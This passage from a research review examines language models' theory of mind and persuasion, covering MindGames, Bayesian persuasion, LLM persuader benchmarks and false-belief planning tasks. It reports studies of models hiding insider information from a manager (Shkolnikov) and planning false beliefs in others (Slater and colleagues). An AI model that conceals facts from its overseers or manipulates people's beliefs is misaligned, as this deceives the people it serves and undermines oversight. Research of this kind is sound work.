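To test persuasion itself, Ma and colleagues had six volunteers talk to the three-step system, to GPT-5, and to GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning. Five graduate students in linguistics then compared the conversations. They judged the system more persuasive than GPT-5 in 43% of comparisons and less persuasive in 26%, with the rest tied. Against GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning, the figures were 43% and 36%. The system led by more on identifying what the volunteer was thinking.

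Nobody measured whether the volunteers changed their minds. Outside readers preferred the system's arguments, which is weak evidence that better inference makes a model more persuasive. Exploratory questions also make up less than 5% of the labelled strategies in the library, so it contains few examples of finding things out by asking.

### Choosing what to reveal

A persuader who understands the listener still has to decide what to say. The economists Kamenica and Gentzkow analysed this decision in their 2011 theory of Bayesian persuasion. A sender commits in advance to a rule for reporting the facts. The receiver knows the rule, sees the report, updates her beliefs by Bayes' theorem and does what she then expects to be best for her.

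Suppose 30% of a dealer's cars are sound, and a buyer will take a car only if she thinks it has at least a 50% chance of being sound. If she learns nothing about the car, she never buys. If the dealer has every car accurately inspected, she buys the 30% that pass.

The dealer can do better with an inspection that passes every sound car and three-sevenths of the faulty ones. Out of 100 cars, 30 sound and 30 faulty ones pass. A car that passes has a 50% chance of being sound, so the buyer takes all 60. She knows exactly how lenient the inspection is, but buying is still as good for her as walking away.

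The dealer can't make the buyer more optimistic on average. Her belief is 50% after a pass and zero after a fail, which averages 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the belief she started with. He can only choose how to spread her beliefs around that average:

V(μ₀) = max E[v(μ)], subject to E[μ] = μ₀.

Here μ₀ is the buyer's belief before the inspection, μ is her belief after it, and v(μ) is the dealer's chance of a sale when she holds that belief. In this example, v is 0 when her belief is below 50% and 1 otherwise. Raising a belief above 50% doesn't make a sale more likely, so the dealer brings as many buyers as he can to exactly 50% and leaves the rest at 0%.

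The dealer can keep some information back because he commits to a reporting rule in advance. The buyer knows the rule, and the dealer can't change it. If he could decide what to report after looking at each car, he would pass them all, and a pass would mean nothing. Milgrom's salesman, who can't lie but makes no such commitment, ends up disclosing everything that matters.

The dealer can design the inspection only if he knows the buyer's initial belief and how sure she needs to be before she buys. His situation matches the revealed condition in MindGames.

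### When the buyer's mind is private

Suppose half the buyers are more cautious and need a 75% chance that the car is sound. The dealer's best inspection for them passes the 30 sound cars and only 10 faulty ones. If the dealer could tell the buyers apart, he would sell 60 cars in 100 to the easygoing ones and 40 in 100 to the cautious ones, or 50 on average.

If the seller can't tell the two kinds of buyer apart and uses the lenient inspection for everyone, he sells only to the easygoing half, 30 cars in 100. The strict inspection satisfies both kinds and sells 40, which is the best he can do without knowing what each buyer needs. If he knew, he would sell 10 more.

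If the seller asks buyers how cautious they are, an easygoing buyer who understands the scheme will claim to be cautious, because the strict inspection gives her a better car. In 2017, Kolotilin and colleagues showed that when a receiver with private information chooses between two actions, and payoffs meet certain assumptions, a sender who asks can achieve only what he could achieve with one reporting rule for everyone.

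The scripted target in MindGames answers truthfully without considering what the persuader will do with the answer, so asking is very useful and has no downside. A real customer may have good reason not to tell a salesman how much she is willing to pay. So a model that had learned to ask the scripted target direct questions might still do badly with guarded people, because it would have to infer more from what they do and what they avoid saying.

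### Language models as senders and receivers

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used Bayesian persuasion to design a test in which one model, the sender, tries to change the opinion of another, the receiver. They took 475 claims from collections of debates and arguments. The receiver rates its support for a claim from 1 to 7, reads the sender's message and rates the claim again. The sender's instructions include the receiver's prior belief and the payoffs of both sides, so the sender doesn't have to infer them.

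With Llama-3.1-8B as the receiver, DeepSeek-R1 raised support by 0.23 points in one round and 1.27 points in three. Over three rounds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised it by 1.04 points, GPT-4o by 0.62, and a second copy of Llama-3.1-8B by 0.42.

Cheng and You then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for moving the receiver towards its side. Its average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38. The training also helped against receivers not used in training. One version of the trained model gained 1.67 points against Mistral-7B, up from 1.34, but the best result against Qwen2.5-7B was only 0.87, up from 0.80. The model had therefore learned more than how to exploit one receiver, but it remained far behind DeepSeek-R1.

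The choice of receiver mattered at least as much as the choice of sender. Even before training, the 3B model moved Mistral-7B by 1.21 points with a single message, almost as much as DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B in three rounds. Cheng and You asked 45 people to review 149 conversations, and the reviewers generally found the receiver's changes of opinion reasonable. But none of the receivers were people, so the gains may partly measure how readily a small model agrees.

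It is also unclear how far the senders were practising Bayesian persuasion. They didn't commit to a reporting rule that the receiver could use to interpret their messages. Cheng and You report that stronger models' messages became less alike as the conversation went on, and treat this as evidence of strategic disclosure, but a model working through a list of stock arguments would show the same pattern. Gains were generally larger when the receiver already had medium or high confidence in the claim. This partly fits the theory, since a receiver near a threshold needs only a small change in belief to cross it. But the study didn't include senders without information about the receiver's prior and payoffs for comparison, so the results don't show that the senders used that information.

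In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) did vary this information. They also tried to replace the missing commitment with a verbal statement. For example, a seller might tell a buyer that when a car is bad, he lies about it 80% of the time and otherwise admits it. If the buyer believes him, she can work out how far to trust his praise. In the earlier example, the dealer's best plan would be to announce that he lies about 43% of his faulty cars. But nothing forces him to keep to that rate, and a careful buyer would wonder whether he is honest about how often he lies.

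In one version of the test, the persuader received the target's prior beliefs and payoffs, while in the other it had to infer them from a description of the situation. The two versions seem similar to the revealed and hidden conditions, but GPT-5 did better when it had to infer the beliefs and payoffs. Using the Bayesian method in everyday language, it persuaded the target 96% of the time in that version, compared with 86% when it received them.

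The likely reason is that He and colleagues also changed the target's instructions. The target knew its own payoffs in the first version, but in the second they told it only to be rational. A simple persuader that relied on the description in both versions also improved, from 63% to 83% with GPT-5 in the role. The second target was evidently easier to persuade, so the comparison can't show how much difference the hidden information made.

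### Acting to produce a belief

People can also change what someone believes without speaking, by controlling what that person sees. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) turns the false-belief task into a test of this. The model has to arrange events so that Sally looks for her marble in the wrong place, rather than predict where she will look.

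In one example, Olivia has to end up in the cafeteria believing that the laptop is in the break room, when it is in reception. Everyone and everything starts in the same room. The solution is to move Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. Characters always go where the model sends them, believe what they see, and never guess about what they don't see.

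Some goals involve beliefs about beliefs, such as making Liam believe that Ava believes something. Slater and colleagues combined up to three simple goals into one task, so a plan for one character could interfere with a plan for another. They created 120 goals and set each in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception, which made 600 tasks.

Six models attempted all 600 tasks, and 40 people attempted 15 each. The table separates the 160 tasks involving only true beliefs from the 440 involving at least one false belief. For the last column, the models read a story in which the goal had already been met and answered questions about who believed what.

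| | True beliefs, acting | False beliefs, acting | False beliefs, answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% | 77% |
| People | 89% | 55% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | under 1% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 0% | 7% |

GPT-5 was the only model to beat people on false-belief tasks, and it did about as well as they did on true-belief tasks. It also completed 60% to 70% of false-belief tasks that combined three, four or five goals. The larger of these tasks came from an additional test.

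The true-belief tasks are a weak test of planning. To make Liam believe correctly that Ava is in the break room, a model can just put them both there. The two Haiku models did this about as well as anyone, but they failed almost every time a character had to miss something. Slater and colleagues call the lower scores on false beliefs a positive signal for alignment, since deceiving someone would usually require creating a false belief. The gap probably reflects difficulty more than reluctance to deceive, because people also score lower on false beliefs and GPT-5's gap is small.

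How well a model answered questions about false beliefs was a poor predictor of how well it could produce them. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions best but completed only about a third of the tasks that required it to produce false beliefs. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, though often on different tasks. It completed 74 of the 102 tasks whose questions it had failed. A benchmark like PersuasiveToM could therefore rank models quite differently from a test that requires them to act.

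The comparison with people needs some care. Models worked in text, but people dragged characters around a picture because people in a pilot had done unexpectedly badly with text. Participants had to leave if they couldn't solve each of two practice tasks within five attempts, which should have raised the human average. But paid volunteers doing 15 arbitrary puzzles may not have tried very hard.

Slater and colleagues also conclude that models are more sensitive to the setting than people are. The evidence for this is weak for false beliefs, because each setting had 88 such tasks and chance alone would make GPT-5's scores vary between settings by about as much as they did.

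GPT-5 could work out the characters' beliefs from a complete record of what they had seen, and the characters had no preferences to discover. The task therefore tests whether a model can plan a change in someone's beliefs when it knows how those beliefs form. This makes it closer to the revealed condition, where o1-preview and o3 also did well.

### Concealing what the other person doesn't know

A persuader who wants to hide something should care whether the other person already knows it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested whether two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, take this into account. Each model played a trading program that had acted on a secret tip about a merger. A manager then asked whether the program had received non-public information. In some versions she had already seen the tip, and in others she knew only what the program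 reported.

Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured the concealing answer before it gave one. With the same payoff either way, this preference was on average 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when the manager didn't already know about the tip. The effect depended heavily on how the question was phrased. The differences were 59 and 25 points with positive phrasing, but only 8 points and 1 point with negative phrasing. The models responded to what the manager knew, but they didn't have to infer it, because it was stated in the prompt.

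None of these tests measures whether a model will ask for the information it lacks, which is where o1-preview and o3 mostly fell short in MindGames.

| Test | What the model has to infer about the other mind | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Beliefs, desires and intentions, from a written dialogue | Multiple-choice answers | On the target's willingness, GPT-4o scored 50% and people 85% |
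| Chan and colleagues | Negotiators' rankings of three goods, from a real conversation | Whether all three places were right | GPT-4 scored 63% and people 91% |
| Kuru and colleagues | A negotiator's priorities, from offers alone | Estimates of the hidden preferences | Models beat older methods in some domains |
| Ma and colleagues | Desire and belief, before choosing a strategy | Agreement with labels, and readers' judgements of live conversations | Better inference and more persuasive to readers, with no measure of changed minds |
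| Cheng and You | Nothing about the receiver's prior or payoffs | Change in a receiver model's opinion on a 7-point scale | DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.27 points in three rounds |
| He and colleagues | The target's prior and payoffs, in one of two versions | How often the target accepted | GPT-5 succeeded 86% of the time with the information and 96% without it, but against different targets |
| Slater and colleagues | Beliefs, from a full record of what each character saw | Whether the model produced the required beliefs | On false beliefs, GPT-5 scored 80% and people 55% |
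| Shkolnikov | Nothing, since the prompt states what the manager knows | Preference for a concealing answer | 33 and 13 points higher when the manager didn't know |

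## What the scores show about machine theory of mind

Against the scripted target, o3 won 6% of games in the hidden condition and people won 29%. Moore and colleagues build a four-step argument on this difference:

1. A persuader can win hidden games reliably only with a causal model of the target.
2. People win more of these games than chance allows, and o3 doesn't.
3. People therefore have planning theory of mind, while o3 shows no evidence of it.
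4. o3 still persuades real people, so it must do so by association, using learned links between kinds of argument and success.

### From losing to lacking a model

Trial and error can beat the baseline without any model of the target, so step 1 is too strong for scores a little above chance. But o3 scored no better than chance, so the interpretation of its result depends on whether a persuader with a causal model of the target could still lose.

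A persuader could have a causal model of its target and still fail to persuade it, because the model can't predict the target's choice without information about what the target knows and wants. Moore and colleagues replied in 2025 that asking the right questions is part of modelling someone, because a persuader who understands that the choice depends on preferences will see the need to ask about them. They concluded that planning theory of mind was "cleanly present in humans and absent in LLMs".

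That conclusion is hard to accept because o1-preview's score jumped after it read one sample game. One game could hardly have taught it from scratch how beliefs and desires combine to produce a choice, so the model must already have been able to work that out, at least with the help of the instructions.

The 2026 paper claims only that o3 shows "no evidence" of the ability, but this is also hard to reconcile with the revealed condition, where o3 won 65% of games. Moore and colleagues say that an agent that does well only in that condition has "a limited capacity" for planning theory of mind. They also say that it could win by association, matching the target's preferences to the available facts. But a persuader who does this is predicting how a new fact will change the choice of a target with an unfamiliar set of preferences. In the food truck example, Grace needed her causal model to make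 that kind of prediction, because her associative model could not.

Step 4 depends on two experiments in the 2026 paper in which people played the target. In one, the researchers gave them a role with assigned preferences, and in the other they kept their own. In the hidden condition, o3 persuaded 51% of the people who were playing a role. The researchers calculated that the same messages would have persuaded the scripted target in only 2% of games, so something other than well-chosen facts must have persuaded most of these people. But by the same calculation, o3 would have succeeded in only 17% of games in the revealed condition, far below the 65% it achieved when it actually played the scripted target. Human persuaders would have succeeded in 2% and 0%. Evidently, neither o3 nor human persuaders always work out which facts would change the target's choice when they can persuade an easier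 listener without doing so.

Moore and colleagues explain this in people by saying that careful reasoning about minds takes effort, so people do it only when they need to. They don't consider whether the same explanation applies to o3. They propose a useful test, based on the theory that people sometimes weigh an argument's content carefully and sometimes go by cues such as confidence or length. If o3 relies on association, human persuaders should do better than o3 with listeners who are thinking carefully.

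### Other reasons for losing

No one seems to have published a reply to the MindGames papers, but Moore and colleagues themselves concede that the scores "do not uniquely identify an underlying mechanism" and name several alternatives.

One proposed explanation is that training may have rewarded long, informative replies and so given models a habit of arguing. This would explain why o1-preview disclosed so much at the start and why a sample game helped it. It explains o3 less well, since o3 asked more in the hidden condition than in the revealed one and still lost nearly every time. It also doesn't explain why the sample game didn't help DeepSeek-R1. Researchers could test the explanation by training a model to ask questions in unrelated work, such as booking travel for customers who leave out their needs, and then having it play without hints. If the habit was the only problem, the model's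 hidden score should approach its revealed score. If it also lacked a causal model of the target, it would ask more questions but disclose much the same facts whatever the answers were.

Weak planning under uncertainty could also explain low scores in the hidden condition, because the persuader has to notice what it doesn't know and find it out before making moves it can't take back. Moore and colleagues report that o1-preview won no more often when they replaced the other player with an automated screening system. If its difficulty were specific to minds, the machine version might have been easier, though 20 games could miss a moderate gain. But o1-preview won 80% of games in the variant with a fixed menu of moves, which suggests that it can plan this way. It wasn't forced to ask before disclosing, but it could hardly have won so often otherwise. A better test would use a machine with hidden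 settings that the player can read at any time and switches that it can never reset. If o3 threw the switches before reading the settings, that would show a general difficulty. If it read them first but still argued before asking in MindGames, that would be stronger evidence of a gap in its understanding of minds.

The target's unusual behavior may also mislead models that are used to more cooperative partners. With people playing the target, o3 made only 0.4 appeals per hidden game and did far better. However, this doesn't explain the end of the o3 game described earlier, where o3 never asked what the target knew even after the target had said it would answer questions. To test the explanation, researchers could program a target that responds to bad arguments, for instance by saying it doesn't want faster development, but still changes its choice only when the facts justify it. If o3's score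 rose to about 65%, its main problem would have been a lack of cues, but if it still lost most games, it would be failing to use what it heard.

Classifier error is the weakest of the four explanations. GPT-4o, the classifier, missed about 18% of the appeals in the audit. If o3 asked everything it needed in every hidden game, never repeated a question that GPT-4o missed, and won 65% of the games in which the target answered, it would still win about 53% of all games (0.82 × 0.65). Classifier error could explain a 6% score only if GPT-4o missed a far larger share of o3's questions than it missed of the appeals in the audit. Relabelling o3's messages by hand and rerunning the target's program would show whether it did.

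### The same test for people

Moore and colleagues predicted that a persuader with planning theory of mind would do well in the hidden condition and improve little in the revealed one. Human persuaders did not improve significantly in any of the three experiments. Their scores went from 29% to 22% against the program, from 34% to 35% against people playing a role, and from 37% to 54% against people with their own preferences (p = 0.077).

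The lack of a gain fits the prediction, but a score of 29% is low. People also lost 78% of the revealed games, which require only part of what the hidden ones do. There are more likely explanations for this, such as confusing instructions, a heavy memory load or little effort, than an inability to work out how knowledge and preferences produce a choice. By the reasoning applied to o3, the losses would be evidence that most people lack this ability, so a model's failures deserve the same caution.

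People may also ask questions out of habit. They kept asking in the revealed condition, where the answers were already on their screens. Moore and colleagues suggest this may be "cognitive inflexibility", and add that asking anyway may be a good strategy with real people. If people do ask out of habit, part of their advantage in the hidden condition comes from a habit that happens to suit the game, unlike a habit of arguing. The people who won all their games are better evidence of planning, since a persuader who asks questions still has to work out which two facts to disclose.

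### Two worlds for GPT-4o

A more direct test for a causal model is whether a language model's answers about minds are consistent with each other. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) ran this test using two small imaginary worlds.

In ContainerWorld, Jason stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The prompt gives the contents, Jason's beliefs about them and his likes and dislikes, and GPT-4o predicts which container he will open. The researchers ran all 243 combinations and compared the answers with a rule-based model of human reasoning, in which Jason walks to the basket only if he thinks the box holds only fruit he dislikes. GPT-4o's answers fitted this model better than simpler ones that left out beliefs, desires or the effort of walking.

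MovieWorld replaces the fruit with films. One starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. Muchovej and colleagues treat the two worlds as logically equivalent, so a model with a single abstract theory of mind should give matching answers in both. GPT-4o's predictions of actions correlated at only 0.48 between the worlds. Its inferences of mental states from actions correlated at 0.78 for beliefs, 0.18 for desires and 0.39 for both together.

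However, the worlds may not be equivalent. Jason can take an apple from a mixed box and leave the oranges, but someone who hates romance can't watch only the action in an action-romance film. He might reasonably wait 90 minutes for a pure action film, whereas under the rule-based model he goes to the earlier action-romance. Some of GPT-4o's inconsistency could therefore be reasonable, and Muchovej and colleagues report no human answers to the film version.

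Their last test avoids this problem by staying within one world. If GPT-4o sees Jason cross the room, it should infer mental states that, by its own predictions, would make him cross. The strict version uses Bayes' theorem:

P(m | a, n) ∝ P(a, n | m) × P(m)

Here m is the mental state to infer, a is the action and n is the other mental states. The researchers used GPT-4o's predictions to calculate what it should infer, and its actual inferences matched these calculations poorly. They also used a more lenient test, which required only that the inferred mental state would reproduce the action. GPT-4o did not always pass this test either, though an earlier account in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that its predictions and inferences agreed "more often than not".

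That is a low bar, because a mental state picked at random would reproduce Jason's action about half the time. In the rule-based model, 85% of cases lead to the box, so a random pick would match about 85% of the time when he opened the box and 15% when he crossed the room to the basket. The inference questions present the box and the basket equally often.

These results count against a unified theory of mind in GPT-4o, but they cover only that model, in a version from May 2024. The researchers took its answers from the probabilities it assigned to the next word, apparently without letting it reason first. GPT-4o also did badly in the revealed condition of MindGames, where o1-preview and o3 did well, so its failures are a poor guide to how those models would perform.

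### Reasoning and robustness

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested newer models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with its reasoning switched on and off. Nearly all of them gave perfect answers to the Sally-Anne stories. The researchers also wrote new stories with the kinds of small changes that had defeated earlier models. On these, Claude earned 10 of 14 points with reasoning and 7 without.

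In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself, pointing out that Jake had packed the box. de Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps models apply abilities they already have more reliably, rather than giving them a new kind of theory of mind. o1-preview's improvement after one sample game fits this account.

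Almost every model still failed on two kinds of change. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase while Adu is out. Adu will see the flower when he walks back in, but Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that he would look for it on the chest. de Haan and colleagues think the models fail because they can't picture the scene. Claude's wording suggests a simpler explanation, that it recognised a familiar kind of story and gave the usual answer.

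De Haan and colleagues reprint benchmark results that support the same conclusion. On reworded Sally-Anne stories, o1-preview answered 100% of false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of true-belief questions. GPT-4o scored 39% on the false-belief questions and 81% on the true-belief ones. So o1-preview's perfect score may partly reflect a tendency to give the false-belief answer whether or not it fits the story.

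### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Even a model that predicts people perfectly may not act on its predictions. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict others' behaviour "literal" theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to them "functional" theory of mind. They measure the second by regret, the reward a player misses by not responding in the best way:

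regret = Σ (r*(t) − r(t)), summed over the rounds t,

where r*(t) is the reward of the best possible player in round t and r(t) is the reward the model actually got.

Their simplest example is 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner that always makes the same move. A win scores 1 point and a loss scores -1. If that move is Rock, the best strategy is to always play Paper, which earns 1 point per round. A player who mixes the three moves evenly averages 0, so their regret is 1 point per round.

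| Player | Correct predictions of the partner's move | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple counting program | 97% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (32B) | 64% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 correctly predicted what would happen next but made little use of its predictions when choosing its moves. The distilled model, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, played about as well as the counting program, but its stated predictions were often wrong. It played worse against a partner that reacted to its moves, with its regret rising to 0.91.

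More recent models show the same gap on harder tasks. *EnactToM* (2026) tests whether simulated agents can coordinate when they know different things. On the hard tasks, o3 answered 53% of questions about beliefs correctly but completed only 5% of the tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a gap between knowing and doing. But *ToMAS* (2026) warns that some coordination failures come from communication rules or tool use and have nothing to do with a partner's beliefs. *DialToM* (2026) applies the distinction to dialogue by testing whether models can forecast where a conversation will go. The model is still predicting as an observer, so this seems closer to the literal kind.

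o3's failure in MindGames doesn't fit neatly on either side. Llama 2 had the relevant information and didn't act on it. In the revealed condition, o3 had the information and usually did act on it well. Its worst results came when it had to go and get the information, which the Rock, Paper, Scissors games never require because the partner's moves are there to see.

### Beliefs inside the model

Researchers can also look inside a language model for a representation of other minds. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave three language models stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. They then copied parts of a model's internal state from one story into another and observed how its answer changed.

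In one story, the first drink is beer and the second is coffee, and the right answer is coffee. In another, the right answer is tea, the first drink. When Prakash and colleagues copied the state from the tea story into the coffee story at the middle layers, the model answered "beer". The copied state must have meant something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the coffee story. When they copied the state from a later layer, the model answered "tea", because by then it had already looked up the drink in the tea story. A second lookup took account of whether one character could see what the other did. The researchers see this as a systematic method of tracking beliefs. It is good evidence against the model merely matching surface patterns, though it comes from very simple stories that the models had answered correctly.

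But the method may not be specific to minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compared false beliefs with two other things that can go out of date: a photograph of a scene that later changes, and a copied list in Python code that keeps its old values when the original changes. In Qwen2.5-14B, one of the models that Prakash and colleagues had studied, much the same components responded in all three cases when a representation no longer matched the world. Their patterns of influence correlated at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and at 0.90 between beliefs and code.

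Sahin and colleagues then extracted the signal for "out of date" from photograph stories and added it while the model answered questions about beliefs. It shifted the answers slightly more than the signal from belief stories did. Transfer from beliefs to photographs was weaker, and they leave open whether the model also has mechanisms specific to beliefs. In people, one brain region responds more strongly to false beliefs than to false photographs.

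Both studies deal only with belief, but a persuader also needs to know what the target wants and how belief and desire together produce a choice. *CoSToM* (2026) tests for beliefs, desires and intentions. It takes a model's internal state at one layer while the model reads a dialogue, passes that state to a second copy of the model, and checks whether the copy can answer questions about the speakers. A correct answer shows that the state contains the information, but not that the model would use it to decide what to say. A more useful experiment for MindGames would examine a model's internal state during a hidden game, to test whether it represents the target's preferences as unknown and whether strengthening that representation makes the model ask about them.

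### What counts as having a theory of mind

Riemer and colleagues make the best case for judging by behaviour. People who rely on a language model as a tutor or negotiator need it to adapt to them, and how it does so makes no practical difference to them. In reinforcement learning, a system with no explicit model of its partner can in principle represent any behaviour that a system with one can, so requiring an explicit model adds nothing to the description of the skill. But the counting program in the table does almost perfectly by this standard. Few people would credit it with a theory of mind, and it would be useless in any game where it couldn't practise for several rounds first.

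Muchovej and colleagues think the internal model matters because no test covers every social situation, and a system that understands how beliefs and desires cause behaviour should cope with situations unlike any it has met. Grace's rumour about free T-shirts is a plan based on this kind of understanding. But the researchers expect near-perfect agreement between predictions and inferences, a demanding standard that they don't show people meet. A persuader also has to gather the relevant facts before an internal model can help it.

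The results fit better with the view that theory of mind is several skills, and that a model can have some without the others. The distilled DeepSeek model adapted well but predicted badly. GPT-4o was much more consistent about beliefs than about desires. In the puzzles by Slater and colleagues, the model that best answered questions about false beliefs was poor at producing them. Moore and colleagues say that o3 excels at computing what to disclose but fails at eliciting a target's mental states. If they are right, o3 has one part of planning theory of mind and lacks another, which is a more specific claim than their contrast between causal and associative styles.

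Under this view, a researcher can explain any odd pattern of scores by adding another skill to the list, so the view needs to make predictions that could fail. If eliciting and computing are separate skills, training a model to ask better questions should raise its hidden score and leave its revealed score about the same.
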